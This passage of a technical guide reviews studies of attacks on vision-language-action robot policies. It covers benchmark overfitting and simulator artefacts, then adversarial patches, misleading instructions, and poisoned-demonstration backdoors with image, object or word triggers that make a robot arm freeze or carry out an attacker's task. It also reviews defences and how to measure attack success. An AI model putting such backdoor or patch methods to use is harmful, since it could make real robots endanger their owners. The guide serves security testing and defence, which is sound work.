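For the third check, Jiang and colleagues looked for policies that had adapted too closely to the test. They moved CALVIN's blocks to new random positions within the range used in training. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed instructions to 3.14, and the share of chains it finished fell from 70.9% to 45.9%. The averages of two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, fell by 0.75 and 0.50. Jiang and colleagues note that later policies lost more, but in relative terms all three averages fell by between 21% and 25%.

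These drops occurred without an attacker or any search for weaknesses. If a tester moves CALVIN's blocks to find a position that defeats X-VLA, the fair comparison is X-VLA's score with randomly placed blocks, 3.14. Comparing the result with 4.17 would attribute to the attack a drop that random placement causes on its own.

SimplerEnv had a similar problem. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success rate at stacking them fell from 59.7% to 31.3%. SimplerEnv's single fixed camera makes it hard to distinguish a high block from a distant one, so X-VLA may have learned to treat every block as if it were on the table.

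LIBERO did much better on a related test. Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states by LIBERO's own method and ran three policies for 10,000 episodes each. All three scores changed by less than one percentage point, which is within the noise, so the policies had not just memorised the official starting states. But LIBERO draws its starting states from a narrow range, and the result doesn't show how the policies would handle a bowl placed outside it.

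The fourth check was whether a policy could score high by training on data that resembles the test, which SimplerEnv's rules allow. Jiang and colleagues trained one small policy for each of the benchmark's four WidowX tasks on 120 simulated demonstrations, with objects within 2.5 millimetres of the official test positions. Together, the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes. The reported result for X-VLA, a model about 40 times larger than each of them, was 92.

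Jiang and colleagues adjusted the demonstrations until the policies scored well, so the score of 91 shows what is possible and isn't a fair estimate of performance. A sticker that defeats a policy trained on 24 nearly fixed layouts may not affect one trained on thousands of real recordings, even though their scores are nearly equal.

### What happens when the scene changes

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus alter LIBERO's tasks to test how well policies cope with natural variation. Testers can use the results as a baseline for many attacks.

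LIBERO-PRO changes the appearance or size of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. Zhou, Xu and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. The policies performed best when the objects' appearance or the wording changed, and worst with new positions and new tasks. Changes to the surroundings affected some models much more than others.

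Not every model fell to zero under every change, although the paper's abstract says that performance "collapses to 0.0%". When objects in the Goal suite were moved, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, but π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of episodes. In a separate test that moved objects by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units on the paper's scale, while π0.5 still succeeded in some episodes up to about 0.4.

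LIBERO-Plus is much larger, with 10,030 tasks covering seven kinds of change. Fei and colleagues tested ten models, three of which appear below. The first row gives their scores on the unaltered tasks.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera position | 0.8% | 13.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 6.0% | 31.9% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 58.8% | 79.5% |
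| Lighting | 8.1% | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 81.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| All changed tasks | 15.6% | 53.6% | 69.6% |

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, which is questionable for the camera, since some tasks move it as much as 75 degrees around the scene or double its distance. They also conclude that the models tend to ignore language completely. OpenVLA is a clear exception, because rewording the instructions reduced its successes by about 70%.

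In the layout tests, several policies did almost as well as before when the researchers added irrelevant objects, but much worse when they moved the target. A tester who puts a decoy on the table might therefore see little effect and conclude that the policy recognises its target, when it may only have learned where the target usually is.

The number of cameras also matters. Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera of three policies that also used a wrist camera, and the policies still scored 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. With both cameras blacked out, they scored almost zero. If an attack on the main camera fails, the tester should check whether the policy can do the task without that camera, and the threat model should say which cameras the attacker can affect.

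More varied training helps with some of these changes. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional runs, its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. Newer models are also more robust. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 scored 84.6% overall on LIBERO-Plus, the highest of 14 models.

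Jiang and colleagues object that many of the changes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus go beyond anything in LIBERO's training data. A policy that fails on them may generalise poorly rather than overfit to LIBERO. This seems right, and the small effect of redrawing LIBERO's starting states supports it. CALVIN's redrawn blocks stayed within the training range, so the drops in performance there are better evidence of overfitting.

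The distinction may not matter to an attacker, who can move the bowl if that makes the robot fail. It matters more to the reader of the security report, because poor generalisation calls for more varied training and may not need a special defence. In either case, the tester should first measure how often a random change of the same size makes the policy fail. If random moves already reduce the success rate to zero, as they did for OpenVLA on the Goal suite, a search for the worst position cannot lower it further.

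These failures can also make a targeted attack look weaker than it is. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. An attack meant to make the robot do both may fail because the policy can't combine the tasks, even when a user asks it to. The tester should therefore give the policy the attacker's goal as an ordinary instruction before running the attack.

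### Later tests of LIBERO policies

LIBERO-MOR is the most useful of the later benchmarks for a security tester, because it pairs each altered episode with a clean one that has the same task and random seed. It has 22 kinds of change, including faulty joint readings and delayed commands, at three strengths. Chen, Li and colleagues ran seven policies for 13,400 episodes each. The policies scored between 79% and 97% on clean episodes and between 39.7% and 62.7% on altered ones. π0.5 had the highest score on both.

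Clean scores were a poor guide to robustness. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95.0% without changes, but with changes GR00T N1.7 averaged 57.4% and AVA-VLA averaged 49.7%. The next table shows how much of its clean success each of the seven policies kept under some of the changes.

| Change | Average share kept | Range across policies |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image blocked | 33% | 23–44% |
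| False readings of the gripper's position | 39% | 29–51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2–69% |
| Delayed commands | 48% | 42–59% |
| Competing text in the instruction | 49% | 0.4–72% |

Averages over the three strengths can hide a sudden failure. π0.5 kept 67% of its clean success under mild blur but only 0.5% under strong blur, while another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at every strength. The two policies would be about equally robust against an attacker who can blur the image only slightly.

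The results for delayed commands are a useful baseline for network attacks. On average, delays reduced every policy's success rate by at least 40% of its clean value, so an attacker who can slow the robot's messages may not need to forge them. A tester who does forge messages should check that the added delay isn't causing the failures.

In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) respond to the complaint about narrow training data. They recorded 2,520 new demonstrations covering 600 tasks and trained each model on them before testing. The test has five levels, each adding a new kind of change to the previous ones.

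| Level | What it adds | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% |
| 3 | Swapped positions and irrelevant objects | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% |

π0.5 was the best of the five models, but these low scores aren't directly comparable with its 97% on LIBERO. LIBERO-X has about four demonstrations per task, compared with LIBERO's 50, and stops each episode at 1.1 times the average human time. More time would have raised the scores, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1.3 times. Time limits also matter when measuring attacks, because an attack that only slows the arm will look much worse under a strict limit.

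LIBERO-Gen tests models separately on familiar conditions, new combinations of familiar elements, and new surroundings. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports that π0.5 was again the best model, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations.

### When the simulator causes the failure

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that some failures come from the physics engine rather than the policy. In one RoboTwin 2.0 episode, the LingBot-VA policy placed a can inside a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

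Zhou, Wu and colleagues call this a contact artefact and trace it to PhysX, the engine that RoboTwin uses. When PhysX 5.3.1 calculates distances, it treats very small triangles as having no area, and some pieces of a thin basket wall are small enough to trigger this error. The engine then calculates that the can overlaps the wall by about 2 centimetres, although they aren't touching. It removes the supposed overlap in one step, which throws the can out.

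A tool called SimuGuard records every physics step and flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or the robot's touch could move them. It can also replay the recorded actions with one physics setting changed.

Most of the artefacts occurred in five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on those tasks, 40 contained an artefact. When the researchers replayed those 40 with a limit on how fast the engine could push the object away, 21 succeeded, so the simulator may not have caused all 40 failures. They also replayed 19 successful episodes that contained an artefact the same way, and 10 failed, perhaps partly because a can thrown into the air sometimes lands back in the basket.

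Correcting the outcomes this way raised LingBot-VA's score on the five tasks from 83.1% to 87.3%. The researchers then repaired the engine with the smaller size threshold from PhysX 5.4.0 and ran new episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, up from 89 before the repair, and no artefacts appeared. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference. Limiting the separation speed throughout an episode is a poor substitute because it changes the task. On one basket task, it lowered LingBot-VA's score from 90% to 50%.

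Software that searches for attacks could exploit this error, for example by making the arm put the can slightly closer to the wall. A damage check would then record that the can was thrown violently, even though the arm had only set it down.

LIBERO and RoboCasa use a different engine, MuJoCo, which resolves overlaps more gradually. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found artefacts in only 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes. However, 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states place an object partly inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes these objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second before the policy acts. This movement barely affects the success rate, but a tester who adds a damage check to LIBERO should switch it on only after the objects settle.

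SimuGuard's flags need human review. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were real artefacts.

Even without such errors, the same test can end differently on another computer. Jiang and colleagues ran one LIBERO Goal task with the same policy and starting state on machines that had the same class of graphics card but different processors. The simulator's internal state differed slightly after the first step. The difference reached the camera images at step 54, the robot's actions at step 58 and the recorded outcome at step 88. Control runs on the same machine were identical.

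### Checks to run before an attack

A tester can run most of these checks with the benchmark's own software:

1. Run the policy without an attack on the machine that will run the attack, with the same software and time limit. Compare the score with the published one and save the result of every episode.
2. Replace the instructions with nonsense, then swap them between tasks that share a scene. If the policy keeps doing the original task, don't count its resistance to wording attacks as security.
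3. For a targeted attack, ask the policy openly to do what the attacker wants. If it can't, choose another goal or another policy.
4. Make random changes of the kind and size that the attacker is allowed, such as moving a bowl by up to 5 centimetres. Use this score as a second baseline, next to the clean one.
5. Find out what data the policy trained on and how closely it matches the test. If the developer doesn't say, limit the conclusion to that particular policy.
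6. Watch a sample of the failures and check the recorded speeds for objects that move without a plausible cause. Do this again after the attack, because the attack may trigger simulator errors that rarely appear in clean runs.

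## Test a manipulation policy against attacks

LIBERO has no attacker, so a tester has to add one. To attack a policy at run time, the tester inserts a few lines of code between the simulator and the policy to change the camera image or the instruction. To attack it during training, the tester poisons some of the demonstrations.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the model. One patch attack made OpenVLA fail in every episode but made another policy, π0-fast, fail in only about a quarter. Much of this difference may come from how well the attack suited each model, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a policy is secure.

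### Altered images, patches and instructions

The least visible attacks change the whole image slightly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write the limit on such a change as:

x̂ = x + δ, where ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ is the attacker's change, ε is the largest change allowed, and p determines how to measure the change. If p is infinity, the size of the change is the largest change to any single number in the input. For example, if each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255 and ε is 8, the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image by up to 8 at once.

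If p is 2, the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values. With the same ε of 8, the attacker could change one value by 8, or 64 values by 1 each. Readers therefore need both ε and p to judge how strong the attack was.

An attacker who can edit every pixel has probably already broken into the robot's software. A patch is more realistic because an attacker could print it. It covers a small part of the view with a visible pattern in any colours, so the limit is on its area. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) used patches of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 × 224 image, and pasted them onto the finished image, so the robot's arm could never pass in front of one.

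Limits on text edits are less standard. *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark submitted anonymously to the ICLR 2026 conference, allows edits to at most a tenth of an instruction's tokens (words or pieces of words).

Software usually finds an effective change by making many small adjustments and keeping those that push the policy further from the correct action. A white-box attacker can calculate useful adjustments from the model's weights, while a black-box attacker has to try variations and watch what the policy does.

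### AttackVLA's three measures of success

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran six run-time attacks and three backdoor attacks on three VLAs, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, using LIBERO's Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites. OpenVLA divides the range of each of an action's seven numbers into 256 steps, as RT-2 does. SpatialVLA adds 3D position information and uses an adaptive grid of possible actions. π0-fast is a version of π0 that outputs its actions in a compressed code called FAST.

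The attacks have different goals, so the study uses three success rates:

- untargeted: the share of episodes in which the robot fails its task
- static: the share in which the arm stays still throughout
- targeted: the share of episodes with a backdoor's trigger present in which the arm carries out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions

Suppose a patch makes the arm throw the bowl on the floor in every episode. The untargeted rate is 100% and the static rate is 0%. The targeted rate doesn't apply, because no one planted the patch as a trigger during training.

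The table shows the run-time attacks, averaged over the four suites.

| Attack | What it changes | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Whole image, slightly | Arm stays still | 17% | 20.1% | 2.45% |
| FreezeVLA | Image | Arm stays still | 95.4% | 73.32% | 59.8% |
| RoboGCG | Instruction | Arm stays still | 79.05% | 6.92% | 0% |
| UADA | Patch | Task fails | 100% | 39.45% | Not run |
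| UPA | Patch | Task fails | 94.15% | 43.55% | Not run |
| TMA | Patch | Task fails | 100% | 54.65% | 24.75% |

Only rows with the same definition of success are comparable. TMA stands for "Targeted Manipulation Attack", but the study counts any failure by the robot as a success for the attack. Its 100% success rate on OpenVLA therefore shows that the patch reliably stops the robot from doing its task, but not that an attacker could steer the arm.

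The untargeted rates also include episodes that the policy would have failed anyway, which matters most for π0-fast. In the same study, versions of π0-fast with a planted backdoor failed in 22% to 25% of episodes when the backdoor was not triggered. TMA's untargeted rate of 24.75% is within that range, so the patch may have had almost no effect on π0-fast.

Averages over the suites hide a similar problem. TMA's rate on SpatialVLA ranged from 23.6% on Object to 99% on Long. The backdoored versions of SpatialVLA already failed 77% to 86% of Long episodes without a trigger, so an attack could add few failures on that suite.

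### Why results on OpenVLA do not carry over

Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model encodes its actions. They suggest that simple encodings such as OpenVLA's, with one step per number, make a model easier to attack. This is plausible for attacks like UADA, which are designed to move OpenVLA's output as many steps as possible from the correct one. FAST packs movements into a compressed code, so that distance can't be calculated the same way.

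However, SpatialVLA's encoding also divides actions into steps, which is why UADA and UPA could run on it. UADA still dropped from 100% to 39.45%, so the difference between step-based encodings and FAST can't be the whole explanation.

The attacks may have been a poor fit for the other models. Li, Zhao and colleagues followed each attack's released code and settings, and researchers had tested most of these attacks only on OpenVLA. An attack tuned on one model and run on another with the same settings isn't adaptive, meaning nobody searched for the second model's weaknesses. Xu and colleagues describe UADA and UPA as tailored to OpenVLA and its seven-number actions.

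Xu and colleagues designed their own attack, EDPA, to change how the model's vision encoder represents the scene, regardless of the model's actions. The encoder turns an image into numbers for the language model. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues made patches for each of three policies and compared them with patches of random noise. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

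| Policy | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

EDPA more than tripled π0's failure rate. π0 differs from π0-fast, but the result weakens the case that this family of models naturally resists patches. Random, unoptimised patches serve as a second baseline, and they caused nearly half of OpenVLA's episodes to fail.

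π0 was still the most robust of the three. Xu and colleagues think cameras are part of the reason. OpenVLA uses one fixed camera, while the other two policies also have one on the wrist, and π0 saw wrist images from the start of its robot training. Even this comparison slightly flatters the attack, because the researchers put a separate patch in each camera's image. With a single printed patch, the two views would have to match.

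An attacker may not need the target's own weights. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier patches overfit to the part of the source model that produces actions. Every such policy has to find its own arm in the image, so they designed a patch that the model mistakes for the arm. They optimised it on one model and tested it on others whose weights and design were unknown to the attacker. Across 12 target models, the average failure rate was 63.68%, compared with roughly 18% to 21% for the best earlier attacks. The 12 appear to be versions of only three designs: OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA.

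One of the controls, an ordinary picture of a robot arm, did better than several of the optimised attacks. Any tester can easily add this baseline.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, suggest why patches can transfer between models. They compared the image features of two VLAs on the same pictures and found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's features from the other's (R² ≈ 0.654). A patch that shifts the features the models share will therefore tend to affect both. This overlap may come from similar pretraining. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, most VLAs inherit a vision encoder trained on public images and text, and developers usually freeze it or adjust it only lightly. A company that keeps its robot policy secret may therefore still be using an encoder that anyone can download.

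The encoding probably matters too, but the evidence for poor adaptation is stronger. A fairer experiment would give each attack the same search time on every model and change only the encoding. Until someone runs one, when an attack developed on OpenVLA fails on another model, the result shows only that this attack did not transfer with these settings.

### Misleading labels, altered wording and a patterned ball

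VLA-RISK covers 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes. Its robot tasks come from LIBERO and VLABench, a benchmark with indirect requests. Its driving scenes come from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Three of its six attack types put misleading text into the image, such as the word "bottle" on a cup. The other three make the instruction impossible to carry out, for example by asking the robot to move a drawer upwards. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but has to try candidate texts on the model and keep the most effective one.

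The reported average success rate is 63.99% for attacks on instructions and 38.91% for attacks on images, and the paper concludes that altered instructions do more damage. The numbers don't support this, because for the robot tasks they come from opposite formulas:

image attack success = (clean success − attacked success) / clean success

instruction attack success = attacked success / clean success

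On the spatial tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 82% of clean episodes, 39% of episodes with misleading text and 71% of episodes with impossible instructions. The published attack success rates are 52.4% for the text and 86.6% for the instructions, but they use different formulas. The text figure is the drop in task success divided by the clean success rate, (82 − 39)/82. The instruction figure is the success rate under attack divided by the clean success rate, 71/82. With the first formula, the instruction attack's rate would be 13.4%.

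The second formula usefully measures how often the robot carries on when it should notice that a request makes no sense. But a policy that ignored its instructions completely would score 100%, even though no wording could redirect it. The overall averages also include driving results, which use a third definition based on how far a predicted path moves from the recorded one.

Yan, Xie and colleagues (November 2025) tried a broader range of attacks in *When Alignment Fails*, but only on a fine-tuned OpenVLA. With access to its weights, they made a patch for the robot's arm that caused failure in every episode, and a patch resembling a small object in the scene that caused failure in 75.4% of episodes. Attacks that changed both the image and the instruction caused average failure rates of 95.6% to 100%.

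Some attacks without any access did almost as well. Meaningless code at the end of the instruction led to failure in 82.3% of episodes, and scattered black and white pixels in 84.9%. Others were much weaker. Adding text in front of the instruction led to an average failure rate of about 40%, and 41.5% on Long. Xu and colleagues measured a failure rate of 48.1% for OpenVLA on Long with no attack, so the added text may have done little there. Yan and colleagues ran just five trials per task and stopped each after 200 steps, compared with 600 in LIBERO's original protocol. The shorter limit could itself cause failures on longer tasks.

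The newest of the three studies, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), uses a physical object. Yang, Liu and colleagues designed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres and put it in the workspace of two policies, π0 and RDT. They tested it on 13 two-armed tasks from RoboTwin, chosen partly because the policies usually succeeded at them. The attacker sees only what the policies do.

| Policy and scene | Success without the ball | Success with the ball |
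|---|---|---|
| RDT, clean table | 57.1% | 25.7% |
| RDT, cluttered | 33.5% | 2.1% |
| π0, clean table | 75.1% | 36.4% |
| π0, cluttered | 35.4% | 1.9% |

The attack needs only black-box access, but it takes a lot of computation. The search ran for 500 rounds on each combination of policy and task, with two evaluations of the pattern per round, or about 26,000 evaluations in total. It took roughly a week on a high-end graphics card, though the paper doesn't make clear whether that was for each combination or the whole search. An attacker would therefore need their own copy of the policy. The ball was tested on the same two policies and tasks it had been optimised for, so "universal" means only that one pattern worked across all of them.

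The comparison lacks a plain ball of the same size, a control that would have been easy to add. Such a ball might also block the view or get in the arm's way. When Yang and colleagues optimised the pattern for jerky movement alone, success fell by only 8 to 12 percentage points. This indirect evidence suggests that a plain ball would not have caused the much larger drops in the table.

| Study | Policies attacked | Access the attacker needs |
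|---|---|---|
| *VLA-RISK* | OpenVLA, π0 and OpenEMMA, a driving model | Ability to test candidate texts on the model |
| Yan and colleagues | OpenVLA | Weights for some attacks, none for others |
| Yang and colleagues | π0 and RDT | Thousands of trial runs, but no weights |

### Poisoned demonstrations and backdoors

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor. The poisoned demonstrations show the robot doing something different whenever a trigger is present, such as a certain object on the table or a word in the instruction. The policy learns this response to the trigger along with its ordinary tasks.

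Li, Zhao and colleagues define the poisoning rate as:

α = m / (n + m)

where m is the number of poisoned demonstrations and n the number of clean ones. If an attacker alters 20 of the 500 demonstrations in a LIBERO suite, the rate is 20 / (480 + 20) = 4%, the rate used for all the backdoors in AttackVLA. That is two demonstrations per task. If the attacker adds 20 demonstrations and leaves the 500 alone, the rate is 20 / 520, or 3.8%.

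Li, Zhao and colleagues also apply the formula to individual training steps, which can give a different result. If the 20 altered demonstrations are twice as long as the clean ones, they make up 7.7% of the steps. A tester should therefore report both numbers.

The next table shows how often each backdoor worked when its trigger was present.

| Backdoor | Trigger | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
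|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Patch in the image | Task fails | 100% | 99.5% | 98.75% |
| BadVLA | Red mug | Task fails | 98.05% | 98.3% | 98.65% |
| TabVLA | Mark in the image | Arm stays still | 97% | 73.75% | 94% |
| TabVLA | Word in the instruction | Arm stays still | 94.5% | 95% | 95.25% |
| BackdoorVLA | Object and phrase together | Arm does the attacker's task | 75.35% | 51.63% | 48.23% |

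Unlike the run-time attacks, BadVLA and TabVLA work nearly as well on π0-fast as on OpenVLA. In both, the attacker trains the model that will later be attacked, so the attack is automatically adapted to it. This is further evidence that π0-fast appeared resistant to patches partly because the patch attacks were not adapted to it.

BackdoorVLA, Li, Zhao and colleagues' own attack, is more worrying because it makes the robot carry out a specific sequence of actions. Its success rate averages 58.4%, ranging from 28.07% on the Long suite to 81.5% on Object. The researchers attribute the low score on Long to the variety of its tasks and the small number of poisoned examples. The measure is also strict, since the robot has to reproduce the whole planted sequence, and a policy that struggles with long tasks will also struggle with a long task planted by the attacker.

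A phrase alone worked better as a trigger than a phrase and an object together, averaging 66.68%. An object alone averaged 46.21%. On OpenVLA's Goal suite, the phrase scored 100% and the object 5.3%. A tester who tries only visual triggers could miss a backdoor that responds to a single word.

On OpenVLA, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 4% increased the attack's average from 61.08% to 75.35%, but raising it further to 10% made little difference. Some of the variation is probably noise, since AttackVLA reports an average of 48.23% for π0-fast at 4% in its main results but 43.2% in its comparison of poisoning rates.

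Ordinary testing might not reveal the backdoor. OpenVLA backdoored with the combined trigger still succeeded in 87.63% of episodes when the trigger was absent, compared with 61% for SpatialVLA and 75.5% for π0-fast. To find out whether the backdoor lowered any of these success rates, a tester needs to compare the model with an unpoisoned copy trained for the same number of steps.

### Trials on a physical arm

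Li, Zhao and colleagues also attacked π0-fast on a real Franka arm in 200 trials. They put a printed TMA patch in the scene and used a blue cube as the visual trigger for the backdoors. In BackdoorVLA's trials, the attacker wanted the arm to put a piece of fried chicken either in a bin or on a plate.

| Attack on π0-fast | What counts as success | LIBERO | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA | Task fails | 24.75% | 42.5% |
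| TabVLA | Arm stays still | About 94% | 20% |
| BackdoorVLA | Arm does the attacker's task | 48.23% | 50% |

They write that the real-world results are lower than the simulated ones, but for this model that is true only of TabVLA. Its drop is large enough to show that a backdoor with near-perfect results in LIBERO can be unreliable on hardware.

The TMA result is hard to interpret. The backdoored robot failed in 40% of trials without a trigger. If an ordinary π0-fast fails about as often on this arm, the 42.5% failure rate with the patch is no evidence of an effect. In one attacked trial the arm crashed into the bin, so the patch may have changed how the robot fails as well as how often. Testing a blank patch in the same place would have helped settle both questions.

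BackdoorVLA's 50% success rate is much more convincing, because a robot would rarely carry out the attacker's chosen task by accident. The demonstration used fried chicken, but an attacker who could make a real arm do this half the time would have a serious weapon.

### Defences that also stop the robot

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested several defences against BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA. One of them, Safe Prompting, adds a protective sentence before every instruction. It cut the attack's success rate from 75.35% to 0%, but the robot's success rate on normal tasks also fell to 0%.

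One of the attacks by Yan and colleagues also put extra text in front of the instruction. OpenVLA's training commands were short and plain, so a sentence of safety advice may differ from them as much as an attacker's sentence does.

The other defences left most of the attack in place.

| Defence against BackdoorVLA | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 75.35% |
| Random noise in the image | 75.63% |
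| Random changes to the instruction | 75.63% |
| Language model that looks for suspicious instructions | 54.67% |
| Image noise and the language model together | 55.95% |
| Safe Prompting | 0% |

It isn't surprising that image noise failed, since the phrase alone can set off this backdoor in most OpenVLA episodes and image noise doesn't change the phrase. The language model did somewhat better, but this trigger was easy to detect because it looked out of place in a household command. TabVLA's text trigger, by contrast, is an ordinary English word, so a filter that blocked it would also block harmless requests that contain it.

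Testing a defence requires an adaptive attack. The tester should assume that the attacker knows the defence, and let them choose a new trigger or search for a new patch while the defence is switched on. Otherwise the result shows only that the defence stops attacks designed before it existed.

Xu and colleagues had more success with retraining. They trained OpenVLA's vision encoder to produce nearly the same output for a patched image as for a clean one. The average failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 65.8%, while the clean failure rate rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. The retraining used EDPA's patches, but it also helped against the two older attacks. The failure rate fell from 97.4% to 61.4% under UPA and from 97.4% to 78.3% under UADA.

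The retraining is real progress with few drawbacks, but the robot is still far from safe. On Long, EDPA still made the retrained policy fail in 91.2% of episodes. UADA was also more effective than EDPA against the retrained policy, so testing only with EDPA, the attack used in the defence's training, would have overestimated the protection. It is unclear from the main results whether the test patches were optimised against the old encoder or the new one. If it was the old one, optimising patches against the new encoder could raise the failure rates again.

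A tester should report a policy's success with and without the attack, both before and after adding a defence. Safe Prompting, for example, looks perfect if its success without the attack is left out.

### Pooled datasets and downloaded models

A developer who downloads a pooled dataset such as Open X-Embodiment is trusting that no contributor, and no one who stored or converted the files, planted a backdoor. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, text-only language models have no direct equivalent of this weakness.

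Poisoning rates from LIBERO don't translate easily to a collection of a million recordings. A 4% rate would mean poisoning 40,000 of them, and an attacker would probably manage far fewer. But developers often fine-tune a general model on a small set of recordings for one robot, and a handful of poisoned files could make up 4% of such a set.

An attacker who supplies a model file has more control than one who only slips recordings into a public dataset, because they also decide how to train the model. In AttackVLA, BackdoorVLA's success rate rose during training and then declined, probably because further training strengthened the normal behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues chose to stop at a point that suited the attack, after 50,000 steps for OpenVLA, 70,000 for SpatialVLA and 5,000 for π0-fast. An attacker who only poisons a dataset can't choose when the victim stops training, so the published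 rates are a better guide to the danger from a malicious model file than from a poisoned dataset.

A valid digital signature on a model file shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't rule out poisoned training data, which the publisher may have used without knowing.

Testers still have no good shared way to measure whether they can find such a backdoor. AttackVLA provides a common set of attacks, but the tester already knows the trigger. A more realistic test set would contain clean and backdoored models that score similarly when no trigger is present, without revealing which models are backdoored. Testers could then measure how many backdoors they find and how many clean models they wrongly flag as backdoored.

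Such a set would also need limits on the attacker, stated as both percentages and numbers of files, and versions of each model with extra clean training. It should also include objects similar to the triggers. AttackVLA's backdoors worked with a cup, a wine bottle or a popcorn container as the trigger, but those tests don't show whether a policy that responds to one cup would also respond to a different one. If it would, a cup in an ordinary kitchen could set off the backdoor by accident, which would be dangerous for the owner but would also give a tester a much better chance of finding the backdoor.

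## Calculate what the attack changed

An attack success rate of 42.5% can mean that an attack ruined almost half of a robot's episodes or that it did almost nothing, depending on what the tester counted as success and how often the same thing happens without the attack. To measure the attack's effect, a tester has to compare attacked episodes with matching unattacked ones, then work out how much of the difference could be chance.

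### Four results that studies call success

| What the tester counts | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails its task | The attack disrupts the robot's work | Whether anything dangerous happened |
| The arm stays still | The attack can stop the robot | Whether the attacker can make it move |
| The robot does what the attacker chose | The attacker can control the robot, at least for that action | Whether other actions would also work |
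| The robot breaks a safety constraint | The attack makes the robot more dangerous | How badly anyone would be hurt |

One episode can count in several rows, and the labels can be misleading. AttackVLA's "static" rate covers TabVLA, a backdoor that opens the gripper. In one physical trial, the arm dropped a piece of chicken halfway through its task. Dropping an object is a different harm from freezing, especially if the object is a knife.

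*SABER* (2026), which attacks VLAs by changing their instructions, uses a separate measure for each attack goal and compares each with an unattacked baseline. On average, the attacks reduced task success by 20.6%, made action sequences 55% longer and raised constraint violations by 33%. Some altered instructions made the robot safer or more efficient, which a tester would miss by counting only the violations that occurred under attack.

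Claims that an attacker controlled the robot need the strictest measures. *TrapVLA* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the robot fails in the way the attacker configured. For example, it checks where the gripper was relative to the object when the gripper first closed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports the share of failed episodes separately from the share of steps on which the robot takes the attacker's chosen action, such as moving forward.

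The success rate also depends on which episodes are counted. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counts only episodes in which the policy can do both the owner's task and the attacker's when asked directly. Suppose 50 of 100 episodes qualify and the attack redirects 40 of them. The success rate is 80% among qualifying episodes and 40% among all episodes. A report should give both rates, because the first measures how well the attack works when redirection is possible and the second is closer to the owner's risk.

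### Subtract the failures that would have happened anyway

AttackVLA defines untargeted success as 1 minus the attacked success rate. Take a hypothetical policy that succeeds in 60% of clean episodes and 57.5% of attacked ones. By this definition, the attack success rate is 42.5%. With no attack at all, it would be 40%. The more useful number is the excess failure:

excess failure = clean success rate − attacked success rate

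Here that is 60 − 57.5 = 2.5 percentage points.

The same subtraction changes how effective the attacks appear against SpatialVLA, one of the three models in AttackVLA. The clean failure rates below come from *SpatialVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the model. The other columns give the failure rate under each patch attack, followed by the percentage points the attack added.

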